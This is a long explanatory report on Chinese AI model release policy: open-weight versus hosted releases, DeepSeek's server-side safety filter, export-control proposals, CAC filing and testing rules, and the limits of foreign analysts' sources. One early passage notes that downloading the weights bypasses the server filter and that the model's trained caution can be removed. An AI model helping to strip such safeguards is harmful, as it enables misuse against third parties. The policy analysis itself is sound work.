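# Who shapes China's rules on releasing AI models: institutions, researchers and the evidence for their influence

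## What is model release policy, and why is it contested in China?

Model release policy determines whether a developer makes an AI model available, to whom, and in what form. Governments set some of this policy by law, and companies decide the rest each time they finish a model. It matters particularly in China because Chinese companies give away models that rank near the best in the world. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third in one ranking the following month, behind two models from the American company Anthropic. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times.

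The dispute is over how far China's developers should continue to release AI models that anyone can download. Such releases spread Chinese technology and win goodwill abroad. They also let hackers and foreign rivals use the models' abilities, and developers cannot take a model back once it is released. Ministries, companies and researchers all have a stake in the outcome, and much of the debate between them is private.

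### Weights, downloads and hosted services

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. R1, the model that made the Hangzhou company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has the file can run the model with a fairly short program that turns a user's words into numbers and uses the weights to calculate an answer.

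A developer that offers a hosted service keeps the file on its own servers. Users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it questions. The developer can watch for abuse, block a customer, fix a fault or shut the service down. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the file online. People can then run the model on their own computers, study it and modify it, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) explains. Not everyone can run the largest models, which can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, but DeepSeek also made versions of R1 with as few as 1.5 billion weights, which an ordinary computer can handle.

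Many Chinese developers both offer their models as an online service and publish the weights. DeepSeek, for example, runs a website and an API, and it publishes weights mostly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Chinese officials usually call publishing weights "open source", although open source in the strict sense would also include the training code and data.

Safety filters show why the difference matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model, describes the filter on the company's official service. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of risky keywords. If something matches, the system sends the exchange to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks the answer against eleven safety standards included with it. The system can then retract the answer.

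If a user asks R1 on the DeepSeek website how to make an illegal drug and it starts to explain, the keyword list flags the exchange, V3 classifies it as a breach of the standard on illegal activity, and the website removes the answer. Someone who downloads R1 and asks the same question on a rented server will see whatever R1 generates, because the keyword list and V3 are still on DeepSeek's machines.

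DeepSeek's researchers compared the model alone with the filtered service, using 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English. The model alone gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, and the filtered service 8.5%. Much of that improvement came from refusals, which rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, so the share of answers that were both safe and responsive fell from about 69% to 64%. The company ran these tests itself and used another AI model to grade the answers, though that model agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample.

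Without the filter, the model still behaved acceptably about three-quarters of the time, because training builds some caution into the weights. But someone who can modify the weights can also train that caution away. The paper recommends that others who deploy R1 build a similar filter, but a developer can do little more than recommend this once the weights are public. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 reflects this limit. The company will test every model it plans to publish with the server's guardrails switched off, 刘 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

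### Development, security and the word *anquan*

The eleven standards in DeepSeek's filter cover weapons and drugs, but also profanity, advice on getting around network restrictions, and predictions that might cause panic, such as a coming stock-market crash. An English speaker would probably call some of these matters of safety and others matters of security or censorship, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can cover all of them.

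The Stanford scholar Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin. Translators have to choose which English word to use for *anquan*. The title of a Chinese national standard for generative AI services contains the word twice, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety".

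An official who calls for *anquan* may be worried about losing human control of AI, about hackers, about political content, or about all of them, so the word alone is weak evidence that safety researchers have persuaded anybody. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) explained why it wanted export controls on some AI technologies, in a question-and-answer text published by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). One of its two headings on AI is about keeping the technology *anquan* and controllable. Under it the ministry lists attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems; malicious groups obtaining the technology; and the need to keep AI under human control. Only the last of these is what AI safety researchers usually mean by loss of control.

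The official formula governing the whole subject is that development and security deserve equal emphasis. Webster traces it to 2014, when Xi Jinping, China's leader, called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2023 rules on public generative AI services commit the state to the same balance. Xi repeated both themes in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he gave four views on international AI development. The first was about openness, and he encouraged "open source and openness". In the second, he called for risk awareness, security and controllability. The Ministry of Commerce's October text follows the same pattern, and one of its two headings on AI is about encouraging open source and sharing.

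Webster disputes some observers' reading of Xi's line on open source as a promise that open-weight releases would continue whatever the risk, and he seems to be right. The phrase "open source and openness" already appeared in a 2017 national AI plan, before today's language models existed, so its return in 2026 is hardly a new commitment to publishing weights. Xi's line also includes no rule for weighing openness against risk, so officials could cite it to approve one release and block the next.

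The Chinese government's actions are a better guide to its release policy than its slogans. Webster argues that Beijing can stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means" but allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 (from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu), so officials did not regard those releases as an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable for those three models, but it provides little evidence of how officials would treat stronger ones. Stanford HAI had already cautioned in December 2025 that the government's support for open-weight models is not guaranteed to last.

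### How Chinese rules rank

The rank of a Chinese document shows how firmly it binds and who can change it. The Legislation Law, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes as semi-constitutional, sets the ranking. The constitution comes first, followed by laws passed by the national legislature, administrative regulations from the State Council (the cabinet), and then the rules of individual ministries and local governments, as China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* explains. A ministry has to stay within the laws and regulations above it. When the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) revised the export catalogue, China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, they cited both the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulations on technology trade, in 商务部、科技部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告*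 (2025). The 2023 generative AI rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, also rank as ministry rules, since seven government bodies issued them jointly. Technical standards fall outside this ranking. Most are only recommendations, but some are mandatory, and in 2026 the national standards authority ordered work on 29 mandatory ones, including a standard on the security of AI agents, in a notice from 国家标准委 (2026). Communist Party directives are also outside the ranking, but in practice they can outweigh everything below the constitution, because the Party leads the state and the officials who write the rules answer to it. Party and state bodies also overlap, and Chatham House counts the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of public AI services, among the key Party bodies.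 A Party decision can redirect a ministry without any change to published law, and people outside the system may never see the decision.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, and the chip maker Nvidia suffers the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history, as Stanford HAI recounts.
- 15 July 2025: MOFCOM and MOST revise the export catalogue, adding technology for making battery cathodes, according to the Japanese trade agency JETRO.
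- September 2025: DeepSeek publishes peer-reviewed safety findings on its open models in the journal *Nature*, a first for a major AI company by the account in Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).
- June 2026: Officials begin closed-door talks on limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* relates.
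- 17 July 2026: Xi speaks at the World AI Conference, shortly after the launch of Kimi K3.
- September 2026: China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).
- 16 October 2026: MOFCOM and MOST issue Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue and makes exporters register transfers in the meantime.
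- 15 November 2026: Public comment on the proposal closes.
- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek publishes a policy with stricter checks before it releases the weights of its strongest models.

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

A company in Hangzhou that has just trained a model may want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, put the weights online, or install the model for a customer in Brazil. These raise different legal questions, though news reports often call all three "releasing" the model.

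The CAC regulates a service under the 2023 rules when the public in China can use it. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator (Library of Congress, 2023). A company that uses the model only in its own offices has no service to register.

Publishing a model's weights makes it available to everyone at once, in China and abroad. Whoever downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for the Chinese public takes on the duties of a provider; publishing the weights does not by itself offer the public a chatbot. A company can therefore decide separately whether to publish weights and whether to offer a hosted service. DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for the two, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so it may approve a model for its hosted service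 without releasing the weights.

MOFCOM regulates technology transfers abroad. The export catalogue lists prohibited technologies and restricted ones, which need a licence. Exporters may send any other technology abroad freely, though JETRO notes that they must still register the contract. The ministry's test for AI models is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, by the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026). When the Brazilian customer sends questions to a server in Hangzhou and receives answers, the technology stays in China, so the proposed controls would not apply. They would apply if the company installed a restricted model on the customer's own machines in São Paulo.

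Open-weight release involves both of the last two decisions, because anyone can download the weights, including foreigners. Under the October proposal, publishing restricted AI technology as open source would count as an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry intends to grant almost as soon as the company applies.

Press coverage of the summer's talks shows how easily the three can be confused. AsiaOne describes talks about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Chatham House, drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes talks about whether foreigners may download weights. Gradient Flow reports that the talks covered both open and closed models. A foreign business that relied on a Chinese API could have read AsiaOne's account as a threat to its supply, but the proposal that followed in October left API access unchanged.

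## How do analysts outside China study its AI governance, and how reliable are they?

Chinese ministries seldom explain how they reach decisions and often meet companies in private, so foreign analysts piece the process together from speeches, rules and their drafts, scholars' articles, official counts, conversations and leaks. These analysts are fairly reliable about the contents of published documents and when particular wording first appeared. They know much less about why officials chose that wording or who persuaded them, and judging researchers' influence requires knowing both.

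### Translation and close reading

Most foreign work begins with translation. DigiChina, a Stanford project, translates Chinese technology policy and asks specialists to comment on it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates articles by Chinese researchers and journalists in his newsletter ChinAI. CSET translates mainly official texts, such as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), about a meeting at which the Communist Party's top leaders studied AI. CSET linked that translation to an archived copy of the Chinese text, so readers can check it even if the original disappears from the web.

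But the Chinese text was itself a summary by state media, so even an accurate translation leaves out whatever the editors cut. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's richest remarks on AI used to come from these Politburo sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries.

Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of shared concerns. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares documents from the two countries to find risks that both recognise. The US standards agency NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. Alibaba also discusses robustness in a 2023 white paper, but the comparison could not establish that the company means the same thing.

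Analysts now use AI for some translation. The newsletter Sinocism published a bilingual text of Xi's July 2026 speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude translated and an editor corrected. The historian Stefan Messingschlager, in *Lost in translation*, warns that automated translation loses political meaning, because the same Chinese phrase can express obedience, irony or dissent. His main example is "common prosperity", a 2021 campaign that Western commentators took for a return to Maoism although Chinese officials had said it was "not egalitarianism". Because human commentators made that mistake, the example supports his warning about automated translation less than his wider point that readers need to know the political history behind a slogan.

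### Tracing a rule back to its sources

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, traces finished rules back to their origins, a method he calls reverse engineering in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He breaks a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then searches earlier drafts, state media, scholars' papers and company publications to find where each began and who passed it on. When he searched state media for the term "algorithmic recommendation", he found that it emerged in 2017, during a Party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Four years later the term was in the title of a binding regulation.

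The method relies on dated, public texts, so other people can repeat the search. Its main weakness is that it starts from rules that officials adopted. If scholars proposed ten ideas and officials adopted one, a researcher working back from the finished rule may never find the other nine. That makes advisers look more influential than they are. Matching wording also doesn't show whether officials took a phrase from a scholar or both took it from a company or a foreign law.

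Sheehan limited his 2023 study to national documents that deal mainly with AI or algorithms. None of the documents he lists came from MOFCOM, which three years later proposed the controls most directly relevant to open weights. He based his account of the process largely on CAC rules on online content, but officials who write export controls may consult different people.

### Interviews and leaks

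Interviews can reveal things that nobody publishes. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations that several contributors to the Asia Society, an American institution, had at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Leaders of Chinese AI labs told Alvin Wang Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. That same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin saw three possible explanations for the discrepancy: officials had not yet told the labs, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

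Later evidence suggests that the planned restriction was narrow. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Reuters story described MOFCOM meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, so at least three large developers knew that something was coming. The October proposal did not restrict hosted services and offered open-source releases an automatic licence. The lab leaders were right that nobody was making them close their weights, but the ministry was preparing controls, as the reporters had said. Officials may also have disagreed, but no public evidence settles that.

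Leaks are sometimes the only source of information about a closed meeting, but the reader cannot tell who talked to the reporter or why. A company that dislikes a planned rule has a motive to leak it, and so does an official who wants to see how people react. In this case the reporters identified the right ministry and subject, but their accounts disagreed about the scope.

Interviewees also have interests. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest Chinese models changes little, because few people have the computing power to use them at a dangerous scale. That may be true, but Zhipu publishes its own models' weights and so has an interest in the claim.

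Analysts' choice of contacts can also determine their conclusions. Graylin, who talked to lab leaders and people close to the regulators, concluded that "safety" in China mostly means control of information and that labs give little priority to the risk of losing control of AI. Paul Triolo, who spent much of the same conference with safety researchers and model evaluators, reported a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year. Both may be right about the people they met, but neither could observe how officials decide which of those people to listen to.

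### Monitors and counts

Some organisations publish regular digests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, produces *AI Safety in China*. Its September and October 2026 issues covered scholars' draft AI laws, a new safety department at ByteDance and the risks of China's open-weight releases (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, reads government filings, standards and lab announcements for a fortnightly bulletin, as it explains in *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*. Digests like these report small events that newspapers ignore, and their back issues show what people knew at the time.

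But each editor selects for a purpose. Concordia looks for signs of concern about frontier risk. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, looks for repression, and its digest for July 2026 (HRIC, 2026) covered new censorship and surveillance technology alongside the launch of China's international AI organisation. Someone who read only one of them would get a lopsided idea of what worries Beijing. Concordia also takes part in the events it covers. In *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it said the issue was late partly because of its work at the French AI summit. That work probably gives it contacts that an outsider would lack, and perhaps makes it reluctant to embarrass them.

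Counts of filings and registrations look more reliable. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 generative AI services completed the national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025. Local regulators registered another 435 applications, which run on models already on file. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) logs the CAC's notices, which appear every few months.

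These numbers cover only approved services. They exclude any that the regulator rejected or delayed, or that a company quietly abandoned, so nobody can use them to calculate an approval rate. They also concern services for the Chinese public and do not count open-weight releases.

Download figures do cover models with published weights. Cheung and Wang cite data showing that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. These figures are good evidence of what Beijing would lose by ending open releases, but they don't show whether officials consider that loss acceptable.

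### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference is a good test of close reading because the full text is public and specialists disagreed about it within days. Bloomberg headlined its report *Xi bets on open-source AI to challenge US dominance* (2026), and Quartz (2026) wrote that Xi had framed China as the leading advocate for open-source AI. The speech has only one line on open source, which Webster warned against reading as a promise.

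Sheehan annotated the whole speech with 29 notes (Sheehan, 2026, in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*). He compared its line on open source with earlier statements and found a very similar sentence in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in 2023, so he concluded that Xi had restated the existing position. He also expected that a leadership fully committed to open release would have given it more than one line, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and Xi addressed much of the speech to developing countries. An argument based on what Xi left out is weaker than a comparison of texts, and Sheehan treats it only as a reason for doubt.

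Sheehan found another reason at the end of the speech, where Xi quotes an old saying that the wise adapt as times change and then turns to preventing loss of control. Sheehan took the quotation to mean that the plan could change if the technology does, though he added that he might be reading too much into it.

The Chinese text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) supports him more than the official English version does. Both are on a provincial government's website. In the English version, AI is advancing at "staggering speed" and governments must constantly refine their measures against loss of control. In the Chinese, the faster AI advances, the more precisely regulators must judge how strict to be, and the more promptly they must improve those measures. Xi therefore ties the need for precaution to the pace of progress, which the English turns into a general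 duty. The English also omits the formula that development and security deserve equal emphasis, and includes only the statement that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Specialists interpreted Xi's use of "loss of control" differently. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, and she knew of no earlier case of Xi applying it specifically to AI. But she saw no clear sign that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI with the wrong goals. Sheehan warns that Chinese officials also use the phrase for other problems, such as factory systems going wrong. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in how prominently Xi placed AI risks. She thinks that now that China's models are near the frontier, the country has more reason to show foreign audiences it takes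 safety seriously.

Kristy Loke, who wrote part of the Asia Society report, reads the speech as a long-term commitment to openness, which she defines as sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as models. She calls the question of open weights "almost beside the point". Even if her reading is correct, it may be of little use for predicting release policy. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China made a more specific forecast in the DigiChina forum. She thought China was not ready to give up open source "just yet", but expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may release.

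The October proposal fits the cautious readings better than the headlines. It would let open-source releases continue but bring releases of restricted technology under MOFCOM's licensing power. Webster had described a tension that Beijing had not yet resolved, a sensible reading but one compatible with almost any decision. Schaefer took more of a risk by predicting the kind of change seen in DeepSeek's December policy of stricter checks before it publishes its strongest models, though in that case a company set the policy.

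### How much weight a document can bear

Before relying on a Chinese document, a reader should find out who issued it, whether it binds anyone, and whether its wording is new. Xi's speech comes from China's most senior leader, but it has no legal force and its wording is mostly familiar. It still matters because, as Sheehan explains, people throughout the system quote Xi's words to win regulatory fights and research grants.

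| Document | Who issued it | Legal force | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | CAC and six other state bodies | Binding | What public AI services must do |
| Announcement No. 48, October 2026 | MOFCOM and MOST | Registration duty applies now; the 23 additions are a proposal | What the two ministries want to control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | None | Risks that may enter later standards |
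| Xi's speech, July 2026 | China's leader | None | Priorities that officials will cite |
| Model Law on Artificial Intelligence | Scholars at a state academy | None | What those scholars recommend |

Even official drafts can be an unreliable guide to the final rules. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that the training data and output of generative AI be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially impossible demand on chatbots. The final rules came out just after his paper, and he added a note that they were "significantly less restrictive". The 23 AI technologies in the October 2026 proposal could change in the same way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that catastrophic risk from the most capable AI entered Chinese policy discussion through non-binding documents. Citing those documents as Chinese regulation overstates what developers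 have to do.

Analysts need a good memory or a searchable archive to judge whether wording is new. In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Trivium China noticed that Xi had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" in a speech on 8 July. It concluded that his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". One phrase is weak evidence for that, though the Shanghai speech nine days later supports it. Xi's promise to keep AI always under human control uses a formula that predates the latest models. Sheehan traces it to ethical norms that a government expert committee published in 2021.

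Lower-level technical documents often show what a phrase in a speech means in practice. Xi called for emergency response systems for AI. Sheehan points out that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. A foreign safety researcher might instead take Xi's phrase to mean a plan for a model that escapes human control.

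The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, a scholars' text that includes proposals on open-source models, is easily mistaken for official legislation because it looks like a law and its drafters work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which is part of the state. Cheung and Wang explain in a note that it came out of the academy's own research. Neither the national legislature's standing committee nor the State Council asked for it, and its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Concordia AI keeps that label when it covers these texts, as in *AI Safety in China #20*. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it reported a third model law, from scholars at Nanjing University. If a newspaper leaves out the word "expert", its readers will think the government drafted the law. The text becomes evidence about state policy only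 if a later official document adopts its ideas, and even then an analyst has to show where the officials got them.

Cheung and Wang handle the Model Law correctly but are less careful in their title and summary, where they claim that Beijing is signalling and "converging on" tiered governance, meaning stricter rules for more capable models. Much of their evidence comes from journal articles, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, and remarks at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court, made by a professor who does not speak for the court. In their conclusion they concede that the tiered system is still being discussed among legal scholars and in Party media, a claim their evidence supports much better. The newsletter Geopolitechs judged, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that many academic debates on AI governance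 seemed to have little influence on policy. That is one commentator's impression, but it is a reasonable starting assumption about any single scholar's proposal.

### Access to people and sources

Foreign researchers have worried for years that China would cut them off from its databases. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* reports that in March 2023 they learned foreign users would lose access to parts of CNKI, the country's main academic database. The losses included dissertations, conference proceedings, census data and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), though researchers told the outlet they could carry on working.

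Access to CNKI began to return in March 2024, and the University of California's libraries had regained access to its dissertations by April, as the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) records. People still cite the episode as if access had never returned. Foreign analysts can still read what Chinese legal scholars publish on open weights, and Cheung and Wang cite journal articles from as recently as 2026. But the suspension gave foreign analysts good reason to save copies of what they find.

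Access to people is harder to recover. China's security and data laws allow the authorities to investigate or detain foreign researchers over material they consider sensitive, according to Swissinfo. Some scholars have been able to travel to China again since its borders reopened, but others who cannot have switched subjects, Radio Free Asia (2024) reported. In *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, Messingschlager (2026) argues that these problems are part of a pattern, because access to China has become a permission that the authorities can withdraw. He calls the result "patterned missingness", meaning that the gaps in what foreigners know are not random.

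His idea applies well to AI release policy. Law professors publish articles and attend conferences, and safety researchers write papers in English and meet foreigners at summits. Officials at MOFCOM and the security agencies publish little and seldom attend such events. A foreign analyst will therefore find plenty of evidence about what researchers recommended and almost none about what a security official said in a meeting. Even a careful analyst could credit researchers with a decision that the official made.

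Self-censorship is harder to detect because the omitted material is never published, but the incentives for it are clear. Messingschlager writes that critical scholars often lose access to places they study in China, and that fear of Chinese repression abroad discourages scholars of Chinese descent from speaking up. China has also imposed sanctions on MERICS, Arcesati's institute. Arcesati's comments on Xi's speech draw on published texts, which an analyst can study without a visa. An article whose abstract Backer (2026) reposted gathers six scholars' accounts of surveillance and restrictions in their own research. They recommend that researchers openly examine how their own position affects their work, and that the field organise the sharing of knowledge and training. Such openness would help readers judge a study, though it depends on researchers being honest about things they may want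 to hide.

### Funders, aims and critics

Foreign institutes usually want to change something as well as describe it. The Safe AI Forum exists to promote international cooperation on extreme AI risks. The US government has long funded Radio Free Asia, and Trivium sells its analysis to subscribers, who presumably want warning of new rules. The Asia Society's editors presented their conference report as a corrective to views of US–China competition that focus on chips, and in his part of it, Graylin argued for removing a few Chinese companies from American restriction lists on a trial basis. These interests don't make their observations false, but when an author's evidence supports the author's own proposal, a reader should look for the same finding from someone with a different aim.

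An author's aim often determines which facts they present. The Jamestown Foundation published Cheung and Wang's article on open weights as a response to American chip controls. Five months earlier, it had published Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), in which she argues that Chinese models carry the Party's information controls abroad as foreigners adopt them. The two articles are compatible, and someone deciding whether to build on a Chinese model might need both.

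Critics also object more broadly to how people in the West talk about China and AI. In 2023 Sheehan warned against both dismissing Chinese rules as meaningless because the Party can ignore them and using them as a prop in domestic arguments. As an example of the second, he cited Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, who warned against letting China "write the rules of the road". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing America to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that many of the people who promote this story gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. The charge seems fairer when aimed at politicians and company executives than at people who annotate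 speeches, but both groups contribute to the same debate.

Academic critics have also disputed the assumption that everything in Chinese AI policy comes from the top. Xuechen Chen, a political scientist, calls that a "stereotypical narrative" in Northeastern University's *AI governance is not just top-down in China, research finds* (2026). Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo argue in their book *Governing Digital China* that companies such as Tencent and Alibaba have become essential partners of the state, according to *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026). These corrections are useful, but they do not automatically apply to open weights. Chen studied how companies police their content to keep customers happy. Export controls are different because a ministry writes the list and national security is at stake, so any claim that companies or scholars shaped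 them needs separate evidence.

Analysts have practical ways to address some of these concerns. Sheehan labelled his notes on Xi's speech a first draft and asked for corrections, including on whether "5,000 opportunities" for AI training meant 5,000 people. DigiChina published five specialists' views side by side without trying to reconcile them. Messingschlager wants authors to state what access they had and what they could not see, check where digital material came from, and compare several kinds of source.

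Comparing sources helps only when they are independent. Chatham House, Graylin, and Cheung and Wang all describe Beijing's summer talks on restricting its best models, but Chatham House drew on the *Financial Times*, Cheung and Wang on Reuters, and Graylin on both. The three accounts therefore rest on two independent reports at most, and those reports may rely on the same few unnamed people.

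## What must a developer do before offering a model in China?

Before launching a chatbot for the Chinese public, a company has to test it, mainly for forbidden content, and file it with the CAC. A company that only publishes a model's weights probably doesn't have to do either. Outsiders know much more about the rules for public AI services than about the talks on export controls, because the CAC and the standards committees publish most of what they require.

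### Who the 2023 measures cover

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023 and available in English from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Their definition of a provider includes companies that provide these services through an API, so a developer that sells API access to the public has the same duties as one with its own app.

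Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A hospital, for example, can run a model for its own doctors without filing it. The exemption depends on who can use the model, regardless of its capabilities, so a laboratory that trains the most capable model in the country doesn't have to file it either if it uses the model only for its own research.

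A provider is legally responsible for what its service generates, as the producer of online content. If the model generates something illegal, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit their use or cut them off, and must also keep records and report the matter. A developer can carry out these duties for a hosted service, but almost none of them for a model that other people have downloaded.

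Article 17 also requires the security assessment and the filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. The CAC evidently reads it broadly, since its lists now contain more than a thousand services.

### Filing and registration

A company applies through the local office of the CAC. If it offers its own model, the service needs a national filing. If it has built an app that only calls a model already on file, the local office registers the app instead. Once the service is running, the company must show the model's name and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

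By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered 955 apps, according to the latest count, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published on 20 November in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex gave totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The CAC accepted more filings in those ten months than in all of 2025, and the number of registered apps more than doubled. The newest filings include three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human companionship or conversation. Services of that last kind have had their own interim rules since July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所) in its *人工智能月刊* (2026).

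The CAC can delay or refuse a filing, so for a company with a finished product, filing works much like licensing. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that personal guidance for applicants had cut the average wait to two months, according to GMT8 Press's news flash *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If that figure is right, a developer could put a model's weights online about two months before it could legally offer the same model as a chatbot.

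In the first stage of a 2026 clean-up campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to the Merits & Tree digest. That is more than six times the number of services and apps on its lists, so most of these products had presumably never filed.

### The test questions

The security assessment follows a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The first version, TC260-003, called for companies to submit an assessment report when they file (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). A commercial catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as a recommended standard, so companies aren't formally bound by it. But it was written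 to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble persuading the CAC that its service was safe. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. The remaining fourteen cover harm to individuals' rights, inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, and commercial offences such as copyright infringement.

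The company must first check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It also needs a list of at least 10,000 risky keywords, which it updates every week. It then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

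| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable |
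| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics. It has to train the model to answer politically sensitive questions acceptably, which is harder than blocking keywords.

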